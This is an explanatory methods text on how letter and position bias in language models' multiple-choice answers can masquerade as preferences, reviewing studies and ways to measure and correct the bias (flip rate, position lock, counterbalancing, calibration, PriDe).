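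Once the researchers averaged over the answer orders, base models' answers had an entropy of about 1 regardless of the question or model size. Instruction-tuned models varied more, but their answers were generally no closer to the census. GPT-4 matched the census most closely, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

This offered a simple explanation for earlier findings about whose opinions models reflect. If a model spreads its answers evenly, it will seem to agree most with whichever group is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the census data and again in opinion polls with about 1,500 questions for the United States and 2,300 for other countries. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models best matched people who were on lower incomes, politically moderate, or Protestant or Catholic.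 In those polls, these groups had the most evenly spread answers. Santurkar and colleagues had also reported that training on human feedback moved models toward liberal, educated and wealthy groups. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that answer bias could explain this shift too. As in the tea experiment, answers changed after training and researchers read this as a change in views.

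The study is strong evidence that the unadjusted answers mostly reflected bias, but weaker evidence that the models had no preferences. The researchers averaged probabilities, not log-odds, so a small model with a moderate preference and a very strong A-bias would still end up near an even spread. The census questions also ask about a person whom the prompt does not describe, so an even spread is a reasonable answer to many of them. The opinion polls are the better test for claims about views.

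Later work supports the warning about bias more than the idea that models have no opinions. Didenko and colleagues review the dispute and cite Shen and colleagues, who studied ten models and found substantial selection bias with every scoring method. They also cite Kabir and colleagues, who found that models' cultural leanings became stronger when the models could answer freely, and Moore and colleagues, who found answers fairly consistent between multiple-choice and open questions. Didenko and colleagues also tested twenty models on questions of cultural values and found that the ranking of the models stayed stable across topics, roles and languages, even where scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. So some models probably have value leanings that the letter probabilities in a poll measure badly.

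### An evaluator that learned to prefer the first reply

The models in the survey study were already biased before the study began. Training can also create a bias, even when the data favour neither position. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) describes an example from Kirin's earlier work. Kirin had trained a small network, called an evaluator, to read a language model's internal states and predict which of two replies a person had preferred. The replies appeared in random order during training, but the preferred reply always came first during testing, and the evaluator seemed to identify it 95.2% of the time.

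When Kirin repeated the test on 8,552 pairs, the evaluator scored 94.9% with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second. In 75.8% of the pairs, it chose the first reply in both orders. Kirin then divided each score into a content part and an order part, using the formulas that give v and b above. The order part was on average 1.5 times as large as the content part. Based on the content part alone, the evaluator picked the preferred reply in 64.7% of pairs, which is better than chance but far below 94.9%.

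Kirin had saved the evaluator after each epoch, or full pass through the training data, and could therefore follow the bias as it changed:

| Epoch | Accuracy, preferred reply first | Accuracy on content alone | Average order part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 63.7% | +0.53 |
| 2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | +1.26 |
| 3 | 88.6% | 65.0% | +0.83 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 63.0% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

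The evaluator's accuracy on content alone rose by less than two points, while its lean toward the first reply grew and then vanished. In the fixed order, this makes the evaluator seem to learn rapidly and then forget most of what it learned. Kirin's first version of the paper attributed that peak to changes in the learning rate during training, but accuracy on content alone has no peak. An experimenter who compared the evaluator at epochs 2 and 4 would have reported a 28-point difference that came almost entirely from b.

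Kirin had checked for order effects in the first version by swapping the replies in 100 pairs. The scores before and after the swap had a correlation of −0.94, which seemed to show that the scores depended on the replies' content. But this check could not detect a constant lean toward the first reply, because adding a constant to every score does not change a correlation.

Kirin trained the evaluator once, and it is a small network rather than a fine-tuned language model, so the size of its bias is a poor guide to what to expect in the tea experiment. It does show that a model can have an answer bias even when its training examples are randomly ordered, and that the bias can depend on when training stops.

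### Answer bias before and after fine-tuning

When the training data do favour a position, models readily learn to favour it too. *Look at the First Sentence* (2020) showed this with BERT, an early language model, on questions whose answers lay in a passage of text. After training on examples with the answer always in the same sentence position, the model selected answers from that position even when the correct ones were elsewhere. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) found that models that represent documents as lists of numbers for search had only mild leanings toward particular parts of a document before fine-tuning. Training on examples with the relevant text at the beginning or the end shifted the representations toward that part.

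Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions has less predictable effects. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, fine-tuned two sizes of Llama 2 on MMLU questions, then moved all the correct answers in the test to one letter at a time:

| Correct answers at | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Original letters | 54.6% | 59.2% |
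| A | 65.7% | 54.8% |
| B | 45.6% | 64.6% |
| C | 58.4% | 56.3% |
| D | 47.8% | 61.5% |

The two models were fine-tuned on the same data but had opposite biases afterward. The smaller one did best when the correct answers were at A and C, the larger one when they were at B and D. The training data still seemed to matter. On CommonsenseQA, whose training answers are spread almost evenly over the letters, moving the correct answers changed the smaller model's accuracy by an average of 1.3 points, compared with 7.7 on MMLU. The larger model's accuracy changed by 2.8 points on CommonsenseQA and 3.8 on MMLU. Xue and colleagues suspect that the balance of letters explains the difference, but the two tests also contain different questions, and a bias shows less when a model assigns high probability to its answers. They also measured the bias only after fine-tuning, so their results give b + d, not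 d alone.

Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025), in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, measured answer bias before and after fine-tuning. They trained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on questions from the American bar exam and compared how often each model chose a letter with how often that letter was correct. Before training, Llama 2 chose C too often and Llama 3 chose C and D too often. These biases shrank as the number of training questions grew, and Llama 2 was close to balance after 75 to 125 questions per area of law. Some of the change may have come from the format, because the answers that the researchers could count came from a different mix of replies before and after training. Before training, 43% of Llama 2's replies and 30% of Llama 3's were malformed, and after 20 training questions per area fewer than 5% were.

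Fine-tuning here reduced the answer bias, so d had the opposite sign from b. A decrease can mislead as easily as an increase. If b = 1 and training lowers it by 0.5, a model with no preference will answer tea 62% of the time when tea is at A, instead of 73%, and the tea texts will seem to have made it like tea less.

The opinion experiment by Liu and colleagues contains the largest change of this kind. They fine-tuned three base models on survey questions. Each training answer matched the majority view of one of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and the share matching each group varied from 0% to 100%. Before training, all three models chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set, and on all of the questions in most sets. Agreement with Democrats at that stage would have measured little more than how often the Democratic answer was listed first. After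 training, Llama-3.1-8B agreed with Democrats on between 0% and 99% of the questions on which it gave either party's answer, depending on the proportions in its training data.

Liu and colleagues did not interpret the untrained models' answers as preferences, because these models had never learned to answer in the required format. That was sensible, but it leaves v unmeasured. They instead based their conclusions on comparing copies trained on different mixtures of opinion, which all started from the same v and b.

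In all these language-model experiments, the training data contained questions with answers to choose from. Texts that simply praise tea contain no answer letters and may change the answer bias less. In the survey study, instruction-tuned models leaned toward A about as strongly as base models did, which is some indirect support for this, although the study did not follow individual models through training. The risk is greatest when the arms differ in format. If the tea texts are multiple-choice questions and the control texts are ordinary prose, training can change the answer bias in only the tea arm. If tea is also always option A, that difference will count as a preference for tea.

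## Measuring answer bias in each arm

Fine-tuning can change the answer bias in one arm and not in another, so an experimenter has to measure the bias separately in every arm, using questions that have no correct answer.

### Letter counts and recalls

The simplest measure is how often the model gives each letter. *PageRecall* (2026) reports these counts for a system that answers questions from a body of literature. The system got 42 of 50 multiple-choice questions right, but it answered A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. Its developers suspected a bias because they thought the correct answers were plausibly spread about evenly across the four letters.

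The correct answers can't have been spread quite that evenly across the options. When the developers asked each question in three orders and took a majority vote, the system got 46 right and chose option D 20 times. It made only four errors, so at least 16 of those D choices were correct. An even spread would put only 12 or 13 correct answers at D, so part of the surplus of D choices came from the answer key.

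Zheng and colleagues avoided raw counts because these counts depend on how often each letter is correct, as well as on the model's bias. Suppose the correct answer is A for 40 of 100 questions and B, C and D for 20 each. A model with no letter bias that answers 80% of the questions correctly and spreads its errors evenly will answer A 36 times and each other letter about 21 times, so its raw counts will look biased toward A.

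Their alternative is the recall spread described earlier (RStd, for the standard deviation of recalls). In the example, the model's accuracy is 80% whichever letter holds the correct answer, so RStd is zero. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) explains that if a model ignores the content of the options, its accuracy on questions where a given letter is correct equals the share of all its answers that pick that letter. In that case, RStd measures exactly how uneven the model's choices are.

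RStd requires an answer key, and a choice between tea and coffee has none. One could count tea as the correct answer. With two options shown in both orders, RStd is the same whichever drink counts as correct, but with more options it depends on which one does. Ok and colleagues describe a four-option question where the model alternates between the first and second options as the list rotates. If the first option counts as correct, accuracy is 100% at two letters and 0% at the others. If the third option counts as correct, accuracy is 0% at every letter, so RStd does not detect the bias.

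### Flip rate and positional skew

Ok and colleagues returned to letter counts and used counterbalancing to remove the main defect of that measure. They asked each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appeared once at each letter. They then computed the pooled SD, which is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all the answers.

Under these conditions, a question on which the model always chooses the same content can't make the letter shares uneven, because that content appears under each letter once as the options rotate. Only a question on which the chosen content changes can add to the unevenness. Ok and colleagues call this a flip. For example, when Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, was asked what kind of energy a radiator gives off, it chose A in all four rotations, which meant heat, then electrical, then solar, then light.

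Let K be the number of options and F the flip rate, the share of questions that flip. Let g be the share of the flipping questions' answers that fall on a given letter, and f that letter's share of all answers. The stable questions contribute exactly 1/K to every letter, so

f = (1 − F) × 1/K + F × g

Subtracting 1/K from both sides gives

f − 1/K = F × (g − 1/K)

Each letter's deviation from an even share is thus F times its deviation among the flipping questions. The standard deviations have the same relation:

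pooled SD = flip rate × positional skew

Positional skew, the standard deviation of g across the letters, measures how unevenly the answers to the flipping questions are spread over those letters. Both factors can be computed without an answer key.

Two models can have the same pooled SD for different reasons. Suppose that each of two invented models answers 100 two-option questions in both orders:

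| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Same content in both orders | 40 | 80 |
| A in both orders | 36 | 16 |
| B in both orders | 24 | 4 |
| Flip rate | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Share of flipping questions' answers at A | 60% | 80% |
| Positional skew | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Pooled SD | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Both models answer A 56% of the time, but Model X's answers depend on the order of the options in 60 questions and Model Y's in only 20. This is a large difference for a preference experiment, because Model X chooses consistently on half as many questions as Model Y.

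The identity holds only when every option appears equally often at every letter. If tea is always at A, a model that consistently prefers tea answers A every time, so its pooled SD reaches the maximum of 0.5 even though it has no answer bias. Ok and colleagues also tried random sets of four orders for four-option questions, and the pooled SD then typically differed from the product by about a sixth.

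### What the two factors track

Ok and colleagues measured flip rate and positional skew in 41 checkpoints (saved versions of models) on 12 benchmarks, taking the most probable answer letter as the model's answer. More accurate models flipped less often, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate. The correlation between accuracy and positional skew was only −0.33.

Part of the first correlation follows from arithmetic. Every flipping question produces at least one wrong answer, so a very accurate model can flip on only a few questions. However, the correlation was still −0.88 on four-option benchmarks where accuracy was too low to limit flipping. Flips were also most common where the gap in probability between the model's two leading options was small. In a random pair of one flipping and one stable question, the flipping question has the smaller gap about 85% of the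 time. This figure was still 76% among questions that the model got wrong in every order.

Positional skew followed the model's letter bias. Ok and colleagues estimated each model's bias toward each letter on 5% of the questions and compared it with the answers that flipped on the rest. On four-option benchmarks, the two patterns had a typical similarity of 0.87, where 1 means they point in the same direction. When they shuffled the letters in the estimate, the similarity fell to about −0.10.

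A choice between tea and coffee has no correct answer, so there is no accuracy to correlate with, but the finding about close options should carry over. A two-option question flips when the answer bias is larger than the content preference, so the flip rate can fall because the bias weakened or because the preferences grew stronger. Positional skew measures how consistently the bias favours one position. If the bias favoured A on every question, every flip would be towards A and the skew would be 0.5, the maximum for two options. A lower value means the bias favours A on some questions and B on others.

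Their closest comparison to a fine-tuning experiment is between base models and the post-trained versions that the models' developers released. The pooled SD and the flip rate moved in opposite directions in 30% of these pairs, or 16% when counting only pairs in which both changes were statistically clear. The post-trained models usually flipped less often, but their remaining flips sometimes favored one letter so much more heavily that the pooled SD rose. In those cases, an experimenter who measured only the pooled SD would have concluded that option order mattered more after post-training, even though it affected fewer answers.

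### Position lock

The flip rate requires one fixed answer per order, but many preference studies sample several answers to each question and report how often the model chose each option. Won, Jang and Kim (2026) found in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* that counterbalancing can make a bias look like neutrality in such studies.

Researchers wrote 18 dilemmas in which no rule decides the answer, such as a choice between consistency and mercy, and put them to nine models in Korean. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times with a single letter, 20 times with the options in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times. Because B stood for each option in half of the trials, Opus chose each option exactly 50% of the time, the same score that a model with perfectly balanced views would get. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options swapped positions and chose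 the same option 93% of the time.

Won and colleagues call Opus's behaviour position lock. It goes unnoticed in a common kind of summary that measures how strongly a model commits to its choices. Their version, the extremity index, is

extremity = average over questions of 2 × |P − 0.5|

where P is the share of answers that choose a given option. It is 1 if the model always chooses the same option on each question and 0 if it splits evenly on all of them. On the dilemma above, Fable 5 scores 0.86 and Opus scores 0.

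Won and colleagues counted a model as locked on a dilemma if its most frequent letter was the same in both orders. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas and had an extremity of 0.06. Opus was locked on 11 and had an extremity of 0.34, and Claude Sonnet 5 was locked on 9 and had an extremity of 0.48. The other six models were locked on at most four dilemmas and had extremities of at least 0.77.

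Lock and extremity had a correlation of −0.986 across the nine models. Won and colleagues don't treat this as a discovery, because a locked question sits near 50% and adds almost nothing to extremity. Extremity on the dilemmas that weren't locked is more informative. It was 0.62 on Opus's seven and 0.87 on Sonnet's nine, so neither model was indifferent where its answers followed the content.

A model can also appear locked by chance. Suppose it has no preference and no answer bias, and in effect tosses a coin each time. In 20 answers it gives more As than Bs with probability 0.412, more Bs with the same probability, and a tie with probability 0.176. The chance of the same majority letter in both orders is

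2 × 0.412² = 0.339

or about 6 of 18 dilemmas. DeepSeek's 18 and Opus's 11 are above this chance floor (p ≈ 0.017 for Opus), but Sonnet's 9 could be luck (p ≈ 0.12). The floor is highest for a completely indifferent model. An unbiased model with real preferences would change its majority letter more reliably and appear locked less often.

### Lock under different access settings

Won and colleagues then put the same dilemmas to the three most locked models under other settings. They had first reached Opus and Sonnet through Anthropic's command-line client, and DeepSeek through a client that left it little room to reason. They now used the companies' programming interfaces (APIs) directly, and then with reasoning switched on:

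| Model | Measure | Original client | Direct API | API with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Position lock | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Opus 4.8 | Extremity | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Sonnet 5 | Position lock | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Sonnet 5 | Extremity | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Position lock | 1.00 | – | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Extremity | 0.06 | – | 0.63 |

DeepSeek returned no answer when it had no room to reason, so it has no middle reading. Opus would look hesitant through one client and fairly decided through another.

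Won and colleagues treat the answers given with reasoning only as evidence that the first readings measured letters more than values, not as the models' true values. They attribute the rise in Opus's extremity to the change of client rather than to reasoning, which was off both before and after the change. Even at the highest setting, Opus reasoned before only 127 of its 720 answers. In a separate test, they added a typical agent's system prompt (standing instructions to the model) to the direct API. Opus's choices shifted by 17 percentage points on average, but not toward the ones it had made through the client. It is still unknown what in the client caused the lock.

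Opus's lock value of 0.39 is 7 dilemmas out of 18, about what a model would produce by tossing a coin, and the value of 0.22 is below this chance floor. Similar counts in later Claude models, three or four dilemmas out of 18, are too low to establish on their own that the lock persists, though Won and colleagues take them as a sign that it does.

### When fine-tuning changes the lock

Fine-tuning can change position lock as a new client did here, and the change can look like a preference gained or lost. In the tea experiment, suppose that each arm answers 100 differently worded questions about tea and coffee, once in each order:

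| | Untrained model | Control fine-tune | Trained arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea in both orders | 30 | 32 | 60 |
| Coffee in both orders | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| A in both orders | 50 | 46 | 16 |
| B in both orders | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Share of answers choosing tea | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Flip rate | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Positional skew | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

When a question has two options and is asked once in each order, a flip (choosing a different option after the swap) is the same as a lock (choosing the same position both times). Each locked question produces one answer for tea and one for coffee, which pulls the overall share toward 50%.

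In a fully counterbalanced test with both comparison arms in place, the trained arm chooses tea ten points more often than the control. But its consistent choices of coffee have also increased, from 12 to 20. A stronger preference for tea could not cause this increase, because with the answer bias unchanged, it would turn locked questions into consistent choices of tea and could only reduce the number for coffee. More likely, training weakened the answer bias and revealed preferences the model already had. If those preferences had favoured coffee, the same change would have looked like a learned dislike of tea. A stronger answer bias has the opposite effect and makes an existing preference look weaker.

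Won and colleagues recommend reporting a comparison of the arms that excludes locked questions, but warn against using it as an unbiased replacement for the overall comparison. Each arm would keep a different set of questions, and a question may no longer be locked because the model learned a preference.

Using letter probabilities avoids part of this problem, because the average of the two log-odds can still show a preference for tea on a locked question.

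### What to report for every arm

For two-option questions with one answer per order, the first four rows of the table above are the most useful numbers to report. They determine the flip rate, the positional skew and the share choosing tea, and they show whether the consistent choices of both options rose or fell together. With more options, the flip rate, the positional skew and each letter's share among the flipping questions give most of the same information. If the experimenter samples several answers per order, the lock fraction and the chance floor for that number of samples are also worth reporting.

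These numbers have to be measured on the preference questions themselves. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, gave six models pairs of responses with scores on five criteria. When one response was at least as good on every criterion and better on some, or the two were equal, all six models gave the right verdict in both orders every time, so a bias check on these easy questions would have found nothing. When each response was better on some criteria, the instructions were to withhold a verdict. The models often picked a winner anyway, and few of those picks stayed the same when the responses were swapped. Five models made consistent picks on between 4.6% and 13.1% of the 1,345 conflicting pairs, and the sixth made none.

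The same study shows why refusals and "no preference" answers need separate counts for each order. Mistral Small 24B, one of the six, picked a winner on 119 pairs in the original order and on 129 after the swap. It picked a winner only when the response that led on more criteria was labelled A, and gave no verdict when the same response was labelled B. Pan and colleagues counted no position lock on these pairs because the model never gave the same letter in both orders, but the order still determined whether it picked a winner.

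Refusals can also create a false lock. In the study by Won and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to choose in 26 of its 40 replies to one dilemma. The first parser (the program that extracts the answer) took a stray A or B from those refusals, so the dilemma appeared locked. A stricter rule, which accepted only replies beginning with an answer letter, removed that lock.

An experiment that uses the probability of a letter as its readout also needs to measure the total probability on the answer letters in every arm. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch, some of them on texts with added reflections based on a set of values, and then tested whether the models chose actions consistent with those values. When asked for a letter, the models gave the first one shown about 95% of the time, whatever it stood for, so the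 researchers combined the letter probabilities from four rotations.

Further training on a chemistry corpus then lowered the total probability on the four letters from 0.599 to 0.135 in an arm trained with the reflections and from 0.857 to 0.123 in the arm without them. The models had become more likely to begin a sentence than to name a letter. When Minder and colleagues reworded the prompt so that a letter was the natural next word, the first arm's score rose from 40.1% to about 56%. Someone who used only the original prompt might have concluded that the chemistry training had eroded the model's values. Experimenters usually divide each letter's probability by the sum for all four, which hides this drop in the total.

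When answers are sampled, the experiment also needs to measure how often the model changes its answer when it sees the same question again with the options in the same order. Ok and colleagues measured this in three OpenAI models. Two answers from GPT-6 Luna disagreed on 16.8% of questions when the order stayed the same and on 21.0% when it changed. For GPT-6.1 Sol the figures were 1.7% and 1.6%, so the few changes in its answers may have had nothing to do with order.

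All arms should also see the same set of option orders, because testing more orders reveals more flips. Ok and colleagues tested eight models on four-option questions and found an average flip rate of 37.7% over the four rotations and 47.2% over all 24 orders.

### Why near-even letter shares prove little

Letter shares close to 50% each, or 25% with four options, mean that the pooled SD is small, but a model with such shares can still have answer bias. If a model answers A in both orders on half of the questions and B in both orders on the other half, the letter shares are exactly even and the positional skew is zero, but the option it chooses flips with the order on every question.

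A model with firm preferences can also split its answers evenly between A and B. Won and colleagues ran their dilemmas in English on a later model, Claude Opus 5, at five levels of reasoning effort. It answered A between 47.9% and 51.0% of the time. Its extremity was above 0.92 at every level, and it was locked on at most one of the 18 dilemmas.

In *DiSCo*, Arora, Saraogi and colleagues (2026) used letter shares to check a test of cultural preferences. They asked six models 304 everyday questions, such as what people usually have for breakfast. Each question had four options from different cultures, none more correct than the others. After rotating the options through all four positions, they found letter shares between 19.9% and 29.9% and concluded that the rotation had largely controlled the letter bias.

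Rotating the options stops a fixed letter bias from favouring any one culture, but the letter shares are weak evidence of how many choices the letters decided. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered A, B, C and D 28.1%, 29.9%, 22.0% and 19.9% of the time, a pooled SD of 0.041. The largest possible SD with four letters is 0.43, so if the model's answers were repeatable, its choice must have changed with the rotation on at least 10% of the questions. An SD of 0.041 is also possible if its choice changed on every question.

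Another part of the study shows that letter shares can be fairly even when a model's choices are unstable. Arora and colleagues added one fact about each option to the prompt and rotated the order of the facts as well. GPT-5.4 Nano chose the same culture in all four fact orders only 36% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the most consistent model, did so 69% of the time. Across the six models, the letter shares still stayed between 18.7% and 30.8%. The models tended to choose the option whose fact came first, and because the facts took turns in first place, this bias was spread across all four letters.

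## Correcting answer bias

An experimenter can ask each question in several orders, so that the answer bias helps every option equally, or estimate the bias and take it out of the answers afterwards. The methods differ in what they need from the model and in how often they put each question to it:

| Method | What the model must supply | Requests per question, two options | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
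| Random order | Answers | 1 | 1 |
| Different labels, or none | Answers or option scores | 1 to 2 | 1 to 4 |
| Cyclic counterbalancing | Answers or probabilities | 2 | 4 |
| Full counterbalancing | Answers or probabilities | 2 | 24 |
| An order multiplied by its reverse | Probabilities | 2 | 2 |
| Calibration on content-free or pooled inputs | Probabilities | About 1 | About 1 |
| PriDe, estimated on 5% of the questions | Probabilities | 1.05 | 1.15 |

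### Random order and different labels

The simplest precaution is to shuffle the options separately for each question and ask it once. Over many questions, each drink appears at A about half the time, so the bias mostly adds noise instead of pushing the overall share in one direction. The balance is only approximate, however. If a model has no preference between tea and coffee (v = 0) and a bias of b = 1 toward A, and tea happens to appear at A in 60 of 100 questions, the model chooses tea about 55% of the time. Giving each drink exactly half of the A positions removes this error without adding questions. Every arm should also get the same shuffled list, so that a chance imbalance doesn't affect only one of them. With one order per question, the experimenter still can't tell which answers would have changed if the options were swapped.

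Changing the labels also takes no extra work, but it does little. When Zheng and colleagues replaced A, B, C and D in MMLU questions for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the recall spread went from 5.5 to 6.8 with lower-case letters, 3.8 with numbers and 8.1 with letters in brackets. Their ablation showed that removing the labels reduces letter bias much more, but the experimenter then has to score the text of each option or have the model write its choice out. Scoring takes one pass per option and usually lowers accuracy. Didenko and colleagues reported losses of 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 on CommonsenseQA. A preference test has no correct answers, but the drop in accuracy suggests that scoring the text captures less of what the model knows, and perhaps less of what it prefers. Position bias also remains if the unlabelled options still appear in a list, so the experimenter has to vary the order anyway.

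### Full and cyclic counterbalancing

In full counterbalancing, the experimenter asks each question with the options in every possible order, then averages the probabilities of the letters assigned to each option. This takes n! requests for n options, so two options need 2 requests, four need 24 and five need 120. Cyclic counterbalancing uses only the n rotations of the list, which put every option at every letter once.

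The rotations don't balance which option comes directly after which. In a list that starts with tea and then coffee, coffee directly follows tea in three of the four rotations, so an advantage from following tea would not cancel. Ok and colleagues compared the rotations with other balanced sets of four orders. The overall flip rate was nearly the same (37.7% against 38.2%), but about one in ten of the answers that were stable under the rotations flipped under a given alternative set. The rotations are therefore good enough for averages over many questions but less reliable for showing that a particular answer is stable.

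Experimenters who run the model locally can avoid some of this computation. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025) processed the text of each question once, then reused the stored result for every order of the options. This saved between 36% and 55% of the tokens. Averaging over the orders raised accuracy in 11 of their 12 combinations of model and test. For example, Llama-3.2-3B rose from 48.9% to 83.7% on a test with eight options. In the twelfth combination, Phi-2 fell from 55.2% to 45.5%.

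Averaging an option's probability across orders necessarily reduced their measure of bias to zero in every case, because the measure records how much that probability varies between orders and the average is the same for all of them. For the same reason, a flip rate of zero after averaging doesn't show how stable the model's answers were.

### Why averaged percentages still depend on the bias

The bias cancels in averaged log-odds but not in averaged percentages, and even a moderate bias makes a difference. Suppose a model prefers tea by v = 1:

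| Answer bias b | Tea at A | Tea at B | Average percentage | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 1 |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% | 1 |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 61% | 1 |

The preference is the same in every row. A bias of 2 adds 22 points when tea is at A, where the percentage is already close to 100%, and subtracts 46 points when tea is at B.

Two arms can therefore have different choice rates after counterbalancing even if their content preferences are the same. If the control fine-tune has b = 2 and training on the tea texts removes the bias, the control chooses tea 61% of the time and the trained arm 73%. That looks like a learned preference of 12 points, although v is 1 in both arms. A change in bias can make a preference look stronger or weaker but can't reverse it.

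The averaged percentage is still the right figure for predicting how often a model will pick an option, though it doesn't measure content preference. If users will see the two drinks in random order, the control will pick tea for them 61% of the time.

Averaging log-odds is sensitive to extreme probabilities. The log-odds of 0.999 are 6.9 and those of 0.99999 are 11.5, so a difference too small to matter in practice, or a rounding error in a stored file, can shift an average of two by more than two units. Experimenters should keep the unrounded log probabilities and check that a few extreme questions don't produce the whole effect.

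With more than two options, the equivalent procedure is to average each option's log probability over the rotations, exponentiate the averages, and divide each result by the sum of the results.

### Multiplying an order by its reverse

In *Unveiling Selection Biases*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked each question twice, with the options in their original order and in reverse. They multiplied each option's two probabilities and chose the option with the largest product, a method that Ok and colleagues call the reversal product. On six tests with GPT-3.5, it raised accuracy by 2.3 to 4.6 points over the average of the two orders.

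With two options, multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding log-odds. The sum for tea is (v + b) + (v − b) = 2v, so the bias cancels and tea wins whenever v is positive. Experimenters who want a probability as well as a winner must halve the sum. Otherwise, a preference of v = 1 becomes 88% instead of 73%.

With four options, reversing the order does not fully cancel the bias. Reversal swaps A with D and B with C, so the first and last options receive the biases toward A and D, and the middle two receive those toward B and C. If the model favours A and is neutral among the other letters, the first and last options both keep an advantage. In exchange, the method needs only two requests, however long the list is.

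### Calibration on content-free and pooled inputs

An experimenter can also estimate the bias once and divide it out, instead of cancelling it on every question. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) introduced a way to do this for classification tasks with GPT-3. The experimenter replaces the text to be classified with a placeholder such as "N/A" and records the probability of each answer. Since this prompt has nothing to judge, any difference between the probabilities should be bias. The experimenter then divides the probabilities on real inputs by these values and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives the corrected probabilities. On a test of classifying news by topic, with no examples in the prompt, the correction raised the largest model's accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9%.

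In the tea experiment, the placeholder question would read "A. N/A, B. N/A". It costs one extra request for the whole experiment. The difficulty is that "N/A" may have content after all. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a task in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. With "N/A" in both places the two texts match, so the model leans toward saying that one follows from the other, and the correction then adds a bias against that answer. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) uses random words from the test's own texts instead and averages over M such inputs:

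prior(label) = (1/M) × sum of P(label | random text)

These texts resemble the real ones in vocabulary, but *Batch Calibration* reports that they also failed on a task that pairs questions with sentences. *Beyond Performance* (2024) estimates the bias from the solved examples in the prompt by removing each in turn and asking the model to answer it. With 8 or 16 examples, this method worked far better than either kind of content-free input, though considerable bias remained on some tasks. The method is of little use for preference questions, because these are safest to ask without solved examples.

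*Batch Calibration* averages the model's answer probabilities over real inputs. This needs no extra requests, because the experimenter already has the probabilities, but it can erase the preference under study. Suppose tea is always at A and the model has no answer bias but prefers tea by v = 1. The model then gives A an average probability of 73%. Dividing by that average leaves tea at 50%, as if the model had no preference. Averaging over real inputs is safe only if every option appears equally often at every letter.

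Wei and colleagues tried a cruder estimate, dividing each letter's probability by the share of about 200 validation questions on which the model had chosen that letter. This helped GPT-3.5 but can't work for every model. Llama-2-7B never chose D on one of their tests, so the correction would have required dividing by zero.

### PriDe

PriDe, by Zheng and colleagues, estimates the bias from real questions without confusing it with content. The method rests on an assumption about how the two combine. For a given question and order, the observed probability of a letter is proportional to a prior for the letter times a probability for the content beside it:

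P(letter) = prior(letter) × content(option at that letter) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The prior covers letter bias and position bias together, because A is always first. Zheng and colleagues assume that the prior and the content probabilities stay the same when the options change order.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln P(letter) = ln prior(letter) + ln content(option at that letter) − ln Z

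The experimenter now averages this over all the rotations. Each letter has held every option exactly once, so the average of the content term is the same for A as for B, C or D. The average of ln Z is also the same for every letter. What remains is

average of ln P(letter) = ln prior(letter) + constant

Exponentiating these averages and dividing by their sum removes the constant and gives the prior. No correct answers are needed at any point.

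Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.80 when tea is at A and 0.60 when coffee is at A. B then has 0.20 and 0.40. Averaging logarithms and exponentiating is the same as taking the geometric mean:

A: √(0.80 × 0.60) = 0.693

B: √(0.20 × 0.40) = 0.283

prior for A = 0.693 / (0.693 + 0.283) = 0.71

To correct the first order, the experimenter divides 0.80 by 0.71 and 0.20 by 0.29, which gives 1.13 for tea and 0.69 for coffee, so tea's share of the total is 0.62. In the second order, 0.40/0.29 for tea and 0.60/0.71 for coffee also give tea a share of 0.62. In the notation of the earlier sections, b is 0.90 and v is 0.49.

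For a two-option question asked in both orders, PriDe therefore gives exactly the same result as averaging the log-odds. Its advantage is that the experimenter doesn't have to ask every question in every order. Zheng and colleagues used all the rotations on a small random sample of questions, averaged the priors from those questions, and divided that average out of the answer probabilities for the rest, which they asked only once. The estimates were stable for samples of 2% to 20% of the test, but 2% of MMLU is about 280 questions. In a preference test with 100 questions, a 5% sample is five questions, which is too few to trust, and asking all 100 twice takes little compute.

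Pooled calibration, which averages ordinary probabilities over both orders, would have given a prior of 0.70 for A here, close to the 0.71 from the geometric mean. The two estimates differ more when preferences are strong. With the same bias but a preference of v = 3, the average probability of A is 0.54, while the geometric mean still gives 0.71. So pooled calibration underestimates the bias on questions where the model has strong preferences.

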